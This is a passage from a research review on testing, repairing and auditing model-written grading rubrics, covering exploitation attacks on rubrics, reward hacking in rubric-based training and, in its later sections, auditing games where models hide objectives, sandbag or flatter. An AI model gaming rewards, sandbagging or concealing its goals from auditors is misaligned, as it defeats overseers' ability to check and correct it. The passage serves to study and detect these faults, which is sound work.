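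For the spreadsheet task described earlier, where a user wants a Total column and no changes to other sheets, the grid would look like this.

| Criterion | Formulas | Pasted constants | Formulas, plus a restyled header elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a column labelled Total | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Totals are correct | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| No other sheet changes | Pass | Pass | Depends on the judge |

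The identical columns for formulas and constants reveal the missing criterion, and the unclear verdict reveals the one that needs better wording.

Hasanbeig and colleagues tested RubricCraft on 259 tasks from SpreadsheetBench v2, using 777 workbooks produced by GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote RubricCraft's rubrics and a plain rubric for each task, and judged the workbooks with both kinds. A workbook counted as wrong if fewer than 80% of the required cells matched the benchmark's reference workbook, and as nearly complete if at least 95% did.

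| Result | RubricCraft | Plain rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Passes a wrong output (312 outputs) | 29.5% | 42.6% |
| Fails an output the benchmark accepts (190) | 0% | 2.6% |
| Fails a nearly complete output (331) | 2.4% | 6.6% |

The benchmark's own checker fails 42.6% of the nearly complete outputs, sometimes without good reason. In one task, the user asked the model to replace fixed numbers with formulas where appropriate. The model replaced the constant 0.053 with a link to a cell containing the same value, and the checker counted this as an error. RubricCraft's rubric accepted equivalent links and gave the workbook full marks.

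However, these gains came mostly from RubricCraft's first drafts rather than the repair loop. Its writer had more detailed instructions than the plain rubric's writer and could see how the reference workbook differed from the original. The first drafts passed 32.7% of GPT-6 Astra's wrong outputs, compared with 47.3% for the plain rubrics. Repairs based on one model's attempt lowered RubricCraft's rate only to 32.1%.

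Attempts from three different models revealed other faults and led to repairs of 29 rubrics, 20 of which had passed the test with a single attempt. AI reviewers audited 19 of those 20 repairs and judged 11 to be improvements, 4 regressions and 4 neutral. They also found the reference wrong on 11 of the 19 tasks, so if several strong models disagree with a rubric, it is worth checking the reference before assuming the models are wrong.

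These repairs made the rubrics more lenient overall. With the repaired rubrics, the judge passed 40.6% of GPT-6 Astra's wrong outputs. In some of those cases the repair corrected a faulty reference, but in others the repair was bad, including one that accepted a mistake all three solvers had made.

### When every solver makes the same mistake

A mistake shared by all solvers is hard to distinguish from an unfair criterion because every attempt fails in both cases. Suppose 5% of a writer's criteria are unfair and every solver fails them, and the solvers also share a mistake on 5% of the sound criteria. Every solver then fails the unfair 5% plus another 4.75% of all criteria (0.95 × 5%) that are sound. A fixer that relaxed every criterion that all solvers fail would be wrong almost half the time.

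RubricCraft re-examines the evidence before it edits a criterion. This helps if the reviewer has information the solvers missed, but a reviewer from the same model family might well accept their mistake as correct. If the solvers share a mistake that no criterion covers, comparing their attempts won't reveal it.

The test can also go wrong because of the files the judge is given. The submitted workbooks contained formulas but no calculated values. When the judge graded these files three times with RubricCraft's rubrics, its verdict changed on 16.5% of outputs. After Hasanbeig and colleagues recalculated the workbooks, it changed on 9.1%. In one bond calculation, the judge used the same rubric but gave full marks to the original file and 2.7 out of 4 to the recalculated copy, which showed a gain of $15,825 instead of $825.

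All of these tests used a frontier model as both writer and judge. A small writer's first drafts would probably have more faults to fix, so repair might help more. But the loop would still need strong solvers, because a small model's own attempts would tend to miss the same things its rubric misses.

### Four things to measure

RubricCraft repairs rubrics for single tasks. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) tests criteria that a developer intends to reuse across many tasks. It compares its method with five earlier ones, including AutoRule, Auto-Rubric and Inverse CAI, which also derive criteria from human preferences.

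| Quality | How the test works | One result |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Three models vote on whether a criterion checks one thing, is consistent, is concrete, has a clear scope and can be judged from the evidence | AutoRule's criteria had 2.12 of these 5 properties on average, PReMISE's had 4.21 |
| Reliability | Different judges score the same answers, one judge repeats its scoring, and a judge scores with reworded criteria | With Auto-Rubric's criteria, one judge changed its winner least often between repeats (13.9%), but different judges agreed least |
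| Preference fit | A judge uses the criteria to predict which answer people preferred | Choosing criteria that usually favour the preferred answer raised accuracy from 65.0% to 68.6% |
| Resistance to exploitation | A model writes answers meant to score well while violating a criterion's intent | Rewriting the criteria cut the success rate of these attacks from 46.4% to 36.0% |

The preference repair removes criteria that distinguish between answers without identifying the better one. For example, a brevity criterion may distinguish many pairs of answers even though people prefer the shorter answer only half the time.

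In the exploitation test, the attacker reads a criterion and writes an answer designed to exploit it. An attack succeeds if the judge gives the answer at least 7 out of 10 and another model, which can't see the score, confirms that the answer violates the criterion's intent. To repair a criterion, a model may limit when it applies, list what earns no credit, or cap the score.

A rubric that judges apply consistently can still be exploited, because several judges can all make the same mistake, such as rewarding a polished answer that invents a refund policy. Judges using Inverse CAI's criteria agreed with each other fairly well (0.56 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement), but 51.7% of attacks on the criteria succeeded. With Auto-Rubric's criteria, agreement was only 0.32, yet fewer attacks succeeded (29.7%).

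Roy and colleagues call the measured success rate a lower bound because a stronger attacker might find more exploits. But people agreed with only 72.7% of the exploits that the checking model confirmed, so the rate includes some false alarms. If that share holds here, about 34 of every 100 attacks on the original criteria succeeded, rather than the measured 46.

Fixing one quality of a rubric can harm another. Choosing criteria by how well they fit preferences lowered PReMISE's score for form from 4.21 to 3.83. Rewrites that made the criteria harder to exploit left preference accuracy almost unchanged, at 64.9%. The preference repair helped on average across three judges, but with the smallest, Qwen3-32B, the repaired criteria still did worse than no rubric.

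### Writing answers to test a criterion

Rubrics on Trial starts with an empty rubric and tests each proposed criterion with two comparisons. In the first, a model writes an answer that satisfies the criterion, then edits it as little as possible to violate the criterion. In the second, the model writes the best answer it can that violates the criterion, then edits it to satisfy the criterion. The method adds the criterion to the rubric only if, in both comparisons, a judge prefers the answer that satisfies it.

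The second comparison is meant to catch unnecessary criteria. Suppose the question asks which of 21, 27 and 29 is prime, and a proposed criterion requires at least two separate checking steps. Removing the steps from a full answer leaves only "29", which is worse, so the criterion passes the first comparison. But a good one-step answer could say that 29 is the only option not divisible by 3. Adding a step doesn't improve that answer, so the criterion fails the second comparison.

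This test could also reject "names two risks" in the annual report example. If the report contains only one risk, a good summary would have to invent another to satisfy the criterion. A judge that checks the summaries against the report should prefer the original.

Yang and colleagues also prove that comparing answers can predict the result of training under an ideal condition. Suppose training ends with a policy that satisfies the whole rubric and otherwise stays as close as possible to its starting point. Let π be the starting policy, S the set of answers that satisfy the rubric, and q any policy that writes only answers in S. The distance between q and π, measured by KL divergence, is

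D(q ‖ π) = D(q ‖ π(· | S)) − log π(S)

The last term is the same for every q, so the closest policy is π(· | S), the starting policy restricted to answers that satisfy the rubric. If training reached this policy, comparing its answers under two rubrics would show which rubric trains the better policy. Real training stops well short of this. The medical policy that Mahmoud and colleagues trained with a strong judge still failed more than half of its inclusion criteria.

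*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from a team with the same lead researcher, describes a system that looks for answers that exploit the whole rubric. An attacker writes an answer that satisfies every criterion but has a serious defect, and a separate quality judge confirms the defect. A repair model then revises the rubric. The system keeps the revision if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer approves the change.

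That condition doesn't guarantee a good answer beats the bad one. As in the annual report example, a new criterion corrects the ranking only if it carries enough weight, and RubricArmor weights all criteria equally. Adding "every risk appears in the report" would leave the accurate summary and the one with an invented risk tied at 3/4. A stricter system could also require a good answer to outscore the attack.

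Both systems improved average preference accuracy on the same nine test sets, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge. Rubrics on Trial raised it from 71.1% to 79.2% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the writer, and RubricArmor raised it from 70.1% to 77.1% with Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Both improved accuracy less when they didn't write actual answers. Rubrics on Trial averaged 74.3% when it compared the text of rubrics instead. RubricArmor averaged 71.7% when its attacker only described possible defects, and on RewardBench's hard chat questions it scored 69.1%, below the 74.7% for unrepaired rubrics.

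Both teams also trained policies with GRPO. The table gives the policies' length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. "One-pass rubrics" are rubrics the same writer produced without testing.

| System and policy | Before training | One-pass rubrics | Best rival method | Tested rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubrics on Trial, Qwen2.5-3B | 16.7% | 18.8% | 19.4% | 20.6% |
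| Rubrics on Trial, Qwen2.5-7B | 29.1% | 31.9% | 35.7% | 38.5% |
| Rubrics on Trial, Qwen3-4B | 40.2% | 42.2% | 43.9% | 44.0% |
| RubricArmor, Qwen2.5-3B | 15.6% | 18.2% | 22.8% | 24.3% |
| RubricArmor, Qwen2.5-7B | 28.9% | 30.2% | 32.4% | 33.6% |
| RubricArmor, Qwen3-4B | 40.0% | 41.7% | 42.2% | 42.4% |

Tested rubrics came first in every row, and RubricArmor led in 13 of its 15 comparisons across all measures. Some of the leads are too small to mean much. The untrained Qwen2.5-3B policy scored 16.7% in one set of experiments and 15.6% in the other, and that 1.1-point gap is larger than either system's lead over its best rival with Qwen3-4B.

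These experiments are also a rare test of small trained writers with a judge that wasn't part of their training. In the Rubrics on Trial comparison, 8B writers from OpenRubrics and Rubric-ARM averaged 67.0% and 67.7%, below the 71.1% of untested rubrics from the larger DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Rubric-ARM beat those untested rubrics on RewardBench's hard chat questions, 78.0% to 73.3%, so training a small writer seems to help mainly on tasks like those it trained on. Neither team tried testing and repairing the small writers' rubrics.

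### Revising criteria during training

A rubric that passes every test before training can still stop being useful, because the policy's answers change as it trains. Three systems therefore revise the criteria, or the task itself, during training.

| System | What triggers a change | What stays fixed | Result with fixed criteria → with the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaRubric | The end of a training stage | The original requirements and their order of importance | HealthBench-Hard accuracy, 4B policy: 10.6 → 13.0 |
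| EvoRubrics | Every training step | Physicians' rubrics, which serve as a guide | HealthBench-Hard score, 4B policy: 27.8 → 36.6 |
| LLM-as-a-Tutor | Two answers that look equally good | The original prompt and criteria | Average on instruction-following tests, 1.7B policy: 50.5 → 52.0 |

In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) wanted to stop judges from crediting content that an answer doesn't contain. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete the content that satisfied it. GPT-4o mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and GPT-5.4 mini in 69.8%. In one example, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after a heart procedure, and the rubric requires the answer to ask where the patient lives. The answer only notes that guidelines vary by region, but the judge passes it.

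At the end of each training stage, MetaRubric revises the rubric's wording and weights. It might change "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". It keeps an edit only if the edit improves the rubric's agreement with a panel of reference judges on held-out answers, and if a separate check shows that the requirement hasn't changed. These conditions prevent the rubric from drifting towards whatever the policy already does.

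The new weight of a criterion is

w = ω exp(τ)

where ω is the starting weight for its level of importance and τ is an adjustment shared by similar criteria. τ rises when the policy fails those criteria more often than average. If it fails one group 60% of the time and the average is 40%, a step size of 1 adds 0.2 to τ and increases the weights by about 22%. Limits on τ keep an optional criterion from outweighing an essential one.

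MetaRubric raised accuracy on PubMedQA's biomedical questions by 6.0 to 20.4 points over ordinary GRPO for three small policies. It beat the best of three other training methods by only 0.2 to 1.8 points, and each result comes from a single training run. MetaRubric also changed the scoring so that an answer earned credit for a criterion only if it contained and supported what the criterion required, so revision wasn't the only difference.

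Fan and Yoon then retrained the 4B policy from the start with MetaRubric's final rubric. The policy's score on HealthBench-Hard rose only from 8.8 to 9.0, compared with 13.0 under the full method and 10.6 under ordinary GRPO with the original rubric. The final criteria seem to suit a policy near the end of training, so a developer can't assume that a rubric refined with one policy will help another.

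*LLM-as-a-Tutor* (Kim, Ho and colleagues, 2026) deals with prompts that have become too easy. Before each pass through the data, an 8B tutor compares two of the policy's answers to each prompt. If their quality looks the same, the tutor adds one requirement to the prompt and matching criteria to the rubric. The original criteria still count, and they are often harder for the policy to satisfy alongside the new requirement.

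Changing the prompt worked slightly better than changing only the rubric, averaging 52.0 compared with 51.0. This makes sense because no fair rubric can separate equally good answers. Choosing which prompts to change made little difference. On a slightly different average, the full method scored 43.2, while adding requirements to randomly chosen prompts scored 42.8.

Adding a requirement can introduce a new fault. In one case, the prompt asks for an email reminding an employee that company policy requires a doctor's note, and every answer gets full marks. The tutor then requires the email to name the policy, although the prompt never gives a name. One answer uses the placeholder "[Company Policy Name]" and gets full marks, while another tells the employee to ask a supervisor and gets 60. The scores now differ, but the new requirement could also reward an answer that makes up a name.

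### Does a policy learn best from its own model's rubrics?

*EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) pairs small rubric writers with a large judge. The writer and the policy are two trained versions of the same 4B or 8B Qwen3 model, and the judge is the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2. At every step, the policy writes four answers to each question and the writer produces four rubrics. The judge scores each answer with each rubric, and the policy's reward for an answer is the average of that answer's four scores.

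The writer's reward has four equal parts. The writer gets a higher reward if its rubrics spread out the answers' scores, cover different topics, resemble physicians' rubrics, and help the policy revise its answers so that they score higher on the physicians' rubrics.

With the 4B model, this produced a HealthBench-Hard score of 36.6%, compared with 27.8% for training on the physicians' rubrics alone. Even a writer that received no further training during the run beat the physicians' rubrics, with 29.1%. Ding and colleagues suggest that rubrics from the policy's own base model are easier to learn from because they fit the way the policy represents information.

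Their experiment doesn't test that explanation, and there are simpler ones. The policy's reward averaged four model-written rubrics but used only one physician rubric per question, and averaging reduces the effect of any single bad criterion. The writer's instructions also called for roughly equal numbers of positive and negative criteria, which may discourage padding. A 4B model may also write easier criteria that some of the policy's answers meet and others don't, whereas every answer might fail a demanding physician criterion. Each result comes from one training run, so chance could also explain a 1.4-point difference, though the gaps on some other tests were much larger.

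The earlier medical experiment by Gunjal and colleagues suggests the opposite, since their Qwen2.5-7B policy learned more from rubrics written by physicians than from rubrics written by a Qwen-7B model. A fairer test would have several models of similar size each write four rubrics per question, with only one of those models sharing the policy's base model.

The EvoRubrics writer also made mistakes that its reward didn't prevent. For a question about warning signs of severe throat swelling, the writer gave −6 points for clear instructions on when to seek emergency care and −7 for listing specific medical signs. An answer that satisfied all four positive criteria would score 32/32 without this information and 19/32 with it. A criterion with the wrong sign can spread the scores as widely as a correct one, so the mistake can't be detected by how much the scores spread.

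Without the physicians' rubrics, the 4B policy still reached 34.0% on HealthBench-Hard, but it got worse on other tests. On RaR-Medicine, another set of medical questions, it scored 41.7%, compared with 56.0% before any training and 60.5% with the full method. The writer and policy had apparently improved together on a narrow set of questions while getting worse on others.

### What testing costs

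Using a small model to write rubrics saves money only if checking them doesn't cost more than writing them. RubricCraft used an average of 13.9 model requests and 575,000 tokens per task. If a large model needs 5,000 tokens to write a rubric, the test uses 115 times as many. Spreadsheets are unusually long, so tests on short answers should cost less. Even then, a cheaper writer would make little difference to the total cost.

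The cost of testing is easier to justify if developers reuse the rubric. PReMISE's exploitation test makes 500 attacks on each criterion, or 10,000 for a rubric of 20 criteria. That might be reasonable for a rubric that covers 100,000 tasks, but not for one written for a single task. More testing also brings diminishing returns. In Rubrics on Trial, accuracy mostly levelled off in the later rounds while the cost kept rising.

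Revising rubrics during training adds computing time to every run. With four answers and four rubrics per question, EvoRubrics needs 16 rounds of judging instead of four. Training the 8B model took 60.5 hours, compared with 33.9 with fixed physician rubrics, an increase of 78%. The large judge takes up most of the extra time, and the small writer adds little.

Revision also makes scores hard to compare over time. In the annual report example, a summary with an invented risk scores 1.0 under the original rubric. If the developer adds a criterion against invented risks with a weight of 5, the same summary scores 10/15, or 0.67. A chart of average rewards would show a sharp drop even though the policy hadn't changed. If the policy then improved enough to return the average to 1.0, the chart would show no net progress.

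A developer can separate the two effects by saving answers from each stage and grading them with both the old and the new rubric. Any difference between an answer's two scores comes from the rubric or from noise in the judging. A fixed set of expert rubrics kept out of training gives a steadier measure of the policy's progress, but it requires some of the expert time that a model-written rubric was supposed to save.

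## How can the model that writes the rubrics be audited?

A small model may write rubrics for thousands of tasks, and testing them one at a time can miss some of its faults. Its rubrics might all slightly favour long answers, though each looks reasonable on its own. Or it might write bad rubrics only for tax tasks, and a reviewer may never read one of those.

### How many rubrics would someone have to read?

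Suppose 1% of a writer's rubrics are bad, and a reviewer recognises half of the bad ones they read. The chance that n randomly chosen rubrics reveal nothing is

P(miss) = (1 − bc)ⁿ

where b is the share of bad rubrics and c is the reviewer's catch rate. Here bc is 0.005, so a reviewer who reads 200 rubrics misses the problem 37% of the time. A 95% chance of finding even one bad rubric takes 598 reads.

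Now suppose all the bad rubrics are about one topic, and half the rubrics on that topic are bad. Each read within the topic has a 25% chance of revealing the problem, so 11 reads are enough.

That saving depends on knowing which topic is at fault. If the topic is one of 50 equally common ones, the bad rubrics still make up 1% of the total. A reviewer who doesn't know the topic and reads 11 rubrics from each will read 550, hardly fewer than 598. An audit therefore needs a quick way to pick out suspicious topics before people start reading.

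A slight lean is harder still, because there may be no bad rubric to find. It only shows up in a count. Suppose a developer records how often a writer's rubrics favour the longer of two equally good answers, which should be half the time. For an 80% chance of detecting a lean at the usual 5% significance level, the number of tasks needed is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / d²

where d is the distance from one half. If the rubrics favour the longer answer 60% of the time, about 200 tasks are enough. If they favour it 51% of the time, it takes about 20,000, and even that lean can add up over a long training run.

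### Why a good benchmark score doesn't clear a writer

Developers often validate rubrics by checking how well the judge's verdicts agree with people's on a benchmark. If the rubrics a model writes lead to the wrong verdict on every pair in a topic that makes up 1% of the benchmark, agreement falls by at most one percentage point. That is less than the standard error on 1,000 pairs with 80% agreement, which is 1.3 points.

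Overall accuracy can hide large faults in a rubric when the test set has an uneven mix of correct and flawed answers. In the cloud-security experiments of Asgari and colleagues, one set of model-written rubrics passed only 5.6% of correct reports but caught 98.6% of flawed ones. The accuracy of these rubrics would be 89% if nine in ten test reports were flawed, but 52% if half were. Uneven test sets are common because developers often build them by planting flaws. Reporting the pass rate for correct answers separately avoids the problem.

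Tests written by the same model can miss the mistakes in its rubrics. Asgari and colleagues had a model write test reports with intended verdicts, then revise its rubrics whenever the judge disagreed with those verdicts. The judge agreed on at least 71 of the 72 reports in every round, yet it still failed 94% of the correct reports when using the rubrics. Both the tests and the rubrics wrongly treated security advice as required, though the task hadn't asked for it. A single revision based on 36 reports with known labels raised the pass rate for correct reports to over 80%.

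Reading a rubric may not reveal its faults. When an answer must pass every criterion, small errors compound, so a rubric can fail many correct answers even though no single criterion looks wrong. Consistent grades don't show that a rubric is sound, because a poor one can force the same error on every answer (*Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges*, 2026). *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (Ding, Pang and colleagues, 2026) found that edited rubrics could keep their agreement on a benchmark and be preferred by reviewers, yet lower agreement elsewhere and make the policies trained with them worse.

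### An audit in five steps

An audit of the writer could combine several methods that researchers have mostly used separately.

| Step | How far researchers have taken it |
|---|---|
| Have the writer and a trusted writer produce rubrics for the same tasks, then score the same answers with the same judge | Tried, mainly to compare overall results |
| Count the changed verdicts by topic and direction | Proposal |
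| Have people decide the disagreements | Proposal, though human labels have helped to repair rubrics |
| Plant known defects to measure how many the reviewers catch | Tried with reviewers of scientific papers and with models comparing single rubrics |
| Train small policies on each writer's rubrics and compare them by rubric-free judgment | Tried in parts, never together |

The software experiment by Raghavendra and colleagues was a writer swap of this kind, and *ImpossibleRubrics* reports a larger one. Each of its tasks requires a conclusion that the supplied evidence can't support, so an honest answer has to say so. Eleven models wrote rubrics for 150 tasks. For each rubric, Claude Opus 5 wrote an attack, which was an answer designed to score well, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored it alongside a fixed honest answer. The attack succeeded if it scored at least as high as the honest answer and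 a verifier, also Opus 5, found that it made claims the task's answer key ruled out.

One task is to give an exact probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, although the evidence includes no such number and no trials of preventing infection. A rubric written by Claude Sonnet gave full credit on one criterion for "0.0%", treating missing evidence as proof of no effect. The attacker's answer of 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, and the honest answer scored 36.

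Attacks succeeded on 8–15% of tasks with rubrics from the strongest models, 17–18% with those from the middle group, and 26% with those from GPT-5.4 mini, the only model classed as lightweight. This suggests that weaker models write rubrics that are easier to exploit. But the judge, Haiku, is also a fairly small model, so the experiment doesn't show how often attacks would succeed if a small model wrote the rubrics and a large one judged.

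The same experiment shows why an audit should first measure how much one writer's rubrics differ from each other. Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each of 45 hard tasks, and on 27 of them attacks succeeded against some of the six rubrics but not others. If two rubrics from the same writer lead to different verdicts on 8% of pairs, a 10% disagreement with the trusted writer is mostly noise.

Changing the verifier made an even bigger difference. With the same 45 rubrics, attacks and scores, the success rate was 33% when Opus 5 checked the answers, 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76% with GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer comparing two writers therefore has to use the same verifier for both, and shouldn't conclude much from either rate alone.

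An audit can also miss a bad rubric writer if the judge mostly ignores its criteria. If the judge were as unresponsive as the 7B one in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, swapping writers would change few verdicts, however bad one of them was. Testing the judge beforehand with some deliberately reversed criteria would show whether it responds to rubrics at all.

### Reading the disagreements

Suppose the developer has 5,000 pairs of answers, and switching rubric writers changes the winner in 500 of them. If neither writer favours longer answers, the longer answer should become the winner in about 250 of those 500, with a standard error of about 11. If it becomes the winner in 300, chance is a very unlikely explanation. The developer can do the same count for confident wording, formatting and refusals.

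Counting the changed verdicts by topic shows where people should start reading. If tax accounts for 100 of the pairs, the developer would expect about ten verdicts to change there. If 40 change, the tax pairs deserve a closer look. Some of the 50 topics will look suspicious by chance, so the developer should repeat the count on new tasks before drawing a conclusion.

These counts only reveal biases that someone thought to look for. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a method that could suggest others. It generated possible explanations for a reward model's scores on 50 pairs of answers, then filtered them using altered versions of the answers. This left six patterns that a policy might exploit. Applying the method to 50 changed verdicts might reveal a preference that the developer hadn't considered, although nobody seems to have tried it on a rubric writer.

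The next task is to find the criteria responsible. With a weighted sum, the gap between answers A and B splits exactly into one part per criterion:

wⱼ(cⱼ(A) − cⱼ(B)) / Σ wⱼ

In the annual report example, the summary with the invented risk leads by 0.3, and the criterion "names two risks" accounts for the whole lead. When an answer must pass every criterion, Asgari and colleagues divide each failure equally among the k criteria that caused it, so each gets a share of 1/k. This is the Shapley value, a standard way of dividing credit. If you add the criteria to the rubric one at a time in random order, the verdict changes at the first failed criterion, and each of the k is equally likely to be first.

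Adding up these shares over correct answers gives each criterion a blame score. In the model-written security rubrics, 92 criteria contributed to failing grades for 34 of 36 correct reports. Sorting those criteria by what they require could then reveal patterns in how the model writes rubrics.

A changed verdict shows that the writers differ, but the trusted writer could be wrong. People therefore need to decide which answer is better, preferably without seeing either rubric, so that a plausible criterion can't sway them. By judging a random 100 of the 500 disagreements, they could estimate how often the trusted writer is right to within about ten percentage points.

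If both writers omit the same requirement, no verdict changes, and the omissions in RubricBench suggest this would happen often. The trusted writer should therefore be a human expert for at least a few hundred tasks. People should also check some pairs on which the two writers agree.

When an audit finds a fault, asking a model to review the rubrics may make them worse. Asgari and colleagues had Opus 5.5 revise good hand-written rubrics over four rounds, and the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97.2% to 5.6%. Across twelve series of revisions by three Claude models, the reviewers deleted 186 criteria. Of these, 78 were the only criterion that caught a particular flawed report, and only two had wrongly failed a correct one. Nine of ten series stayed within five points of their starting quality when the process protected criteria that came from people or human labels and blocked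 any other edit that made the rubric do worse on labelled reports.

### Measuring the reviewers with planted defects

The figure of 598 reads holds only if reviewers catch half of the bad rubrics they read. If they catch only a fifth, the number rises to 1,497. The catch rate could well be that low, since models did badly in Rubrics on Trial when they only read the rubrics.

Researchers who study automated peer review measure how well a checker catches errors by planting some in papers. *To Err Is Human* (2025) planted 90 mistakes in 15 papers to estimate what share an AI checker finds. People also reviewed 316 problems that the checker had flagged in 60 published papers, to estimate what share were real. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) used one clean version of each paper to measure false alarms and three versions with a few errors each. The errors covered four types at three levels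 of severity, and spreading them across three versions kept each one realistic.

An auditor could also test human reviewers with the mix of sound expert rubrics and faulty copies suggested earlier for testing judges. The defects must be subtle. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), models found the first 100 planted errors so easily that the benchmark was useless, and making subtler ones required deleting text as well as inserting mistakes. Deletion matters most here, because missing criteria are the main fault in model-written rubrics.

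Auditors can also plant defects in the answers. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) did this with medical answers to study what HealthBench's rubrics miss, then tested criteria written for each type of error on 500 original and 1,921 altered answers. An auditor could insert invented facts into good answers on every topic and count how often each writer's rubrics lower the score. Unlike a writer swap, this would reveal an omission that both writers share.

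None of these tests shows whether the audit can find a pattern across rubrics. Another proposal would check this by altering a whole batch, for instance making 60% of the rubrics on one topic favour longer answers, and seeing whether the auditors notice.

### Training policies on both sets of rubrics

A bias too small to notice in single verdicts may become visible after training amplifies it. An audit would compare rubric writers, as Gunjal and colleagues did, and judge the results without rubrics, as Mahmoud and colleagues did. It would use several training runs per writer to separate the writer's effect from chance.

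How long such runs must last is a practical problem, and CHERRL, a training environment with known biases planted in the reward, offers some evidence. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define the reward as

reward = clean score + α × b

where b is 1 if the answer has the planted feature and 0 if not. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO, using Qwen3.5-27B for both the clean score and the bonus, and planted one bias at a time. The table shows the training step at which exploitation began, meaning that the bonus was pulling the reward away from the clean score and the feature had become common in high-scoring answers.

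| Rewarded feature | Instruction-following tasks | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | 116 | 91 |
| Phrases of blessing | Not seen | 68 |
| A fixed format | 301 | Not seen |
| Self-praise | 478 | 460 |

The policy found a bias sooner when the feature already tended to appear in good answers. Self-praise was more common in poor answers early on, so the policy took much longer to discover that self-praise increased its reward. How hard a feature was to produce also affected learning. The untrained policy produced the required format only 66% of the time when asked directly, and after discovering the format bias, the policy exploited it more slowly than the other biases.

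CHERRL plants its biases in the judge, but a rubric writer that added the same criterion to every rubric would create almost the same reward. If the other criteria have total weight W and the extra one has weight v, the score is proportional to r + (v/W)c, where r is the clean score from the other criteria and c is the score on the extra one. The ratio v/W plays the role of α, the weight CHERRL gives to a planted bias. The main experiments set α to 0.5. If r is between 0 and 1, this corresponds to giving the extra criterion a third of the rubric's total weight. Even with a bias this large, a run of 100 steps would have exposed only two of the eight planted biases, so a short run in which nothing goes wrong is weak evidence that a writer is sound.

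The final comparison can also be misleading. The policy rewarded for self-praise on instruction-following tasks scored 23.7 on a strict instruction-following test, while one trained without the bias scored 33.3. But the self-praising policy scored higher on Arena-Hard, where a model compares chat answers, with 10.5 against 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the comparing model favors some of the habits the policy learned. People should therefore make some of the rubric-free comparisons.

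Training logs can provide an earlier warning. Wang and colleagues built an AI agent that reads the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores from a run, without knowing which bias is present. In the six runs with exploitation, the better version of the agent estimated when it began with an average error of 20 steps. Two simpler monitors that examined steps one at a time each missed three of the six. Every run contained a single strong bias, and several weak ones at once would probably be harder to detect.

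### What auditing games suggest

In an auditing game, one group trains a hidden objective or habit into a model, and another tries to find it without being told what it is. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit biases in reward models and to conceal that it did so. Three of four teams found the objective. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) report in *Diff Mining* that auditors in a later game, where the hidden behaviour was deliberately poor performance on certain tests, classified only one of five models correctly.

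Such games don't produce reliable detection rates. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) notes that it had only one team of auditors, which couldn't play again once it knew the answers. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human auditors with an AI agent that can repeat the game indefinitely. They built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a subtle political loyalty. The agent questioned each model, then made ten guesses, and won if any of them was right.

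With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. Its best tool, which used a second model to write varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that examined the target's internal activity were less effective. Success also depended on how the target had been trained. The agent averaged 22.2% across all tools on the hardest group of models, which had learned the behaviour from example conversations and then been trained not to confess it.

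One method that worked for the agent could also work on rubric writers. When the agent had a model write the user's side of a conversation, the model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic. This helped the agent discover the model's hidden habit of giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. Having a rubric writer invent tasks might similarly reveal what its training data emphasised.

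The auditing game would also transfer to rubric writers. A developer could train several copies of a small writer, some of them biased on one topic, and test whether auditors can tell which ones are biased. No published game appears to have used a rubric writer. Real faults may also differ from planted ones, because a writer may leave out a requirement without having any hidden knowledge for auditors to find.

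Automated auditors should be tested before anyone relies on their scores. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) gave an AI auditor different background material and measured how much reward hacking it drew out of coding models. Adding an example codebase lowered one model's reward hacking score from 4.8 to 1.3 on a scale from 1 to 10. Adding records of earlier tests raised another model's score from 1.7 to 6.1, though most of the increase in such cases came from a short description of the test rather than the records themselves. A fair comparison of two rubric writers would therefore have to give the auditor the same material for both.

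### Is a small writer easier to audit?

A small model that writes rubrics takes little compute to run many times. If it writes ten rubrics for a task and nine contain the same odd criterion, that criterion reflects a consistent tendency of the model rather than chance. A developer could also retrain the model without one source of data and see whether a bias disappears. CDRRM's rubric writer needed only about 3,000 training examples, so retraining it would take little compute.

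The large judge still needs as much compute for each check. Ten rubrics for each of 5,000 tasks, with 7.5 criteria per rubric and two answers per task, would require 750,000 checks. It makes sense to compare the text of the rubrics first and send only the suspicious ones to the judge.

Open weights help when they are available. The developer can keep the audited version and be sure that nobody replaces it. They can also compare the trained writer with the model it started from. Kocher and colleagues do this by running both models on ordinary web text and calculating, for each possible next token v,

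Δᵛ = ℓᵛ(trained) − ℓᵛ(original)

where ℓ is the raw score a model gives to that token. Tokens whose scores rise most often hint at what training taught. On a model with many planted biases, one pass found tokens related to more than a third of them. If words such as "comprehensive" rose in a rubric writer, the auditor would have a reason to check for a lean towards long answers. But the comparison shows only what training changed. If the original model already overlooked missing information, such as the interest rate in the RubricBench example, nothing would stand out.

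A small model that writes good rubrics takes as much human work to audit as an equally good large one, because the number of rubrics a reviewer must read depends on the share that are bad and the reviewer's catch rate, not on the model's size. If 5% of a small model's rubrics were bad, reading 119 would be enough instead of 598, so a clearly poor writer is easy to catch.
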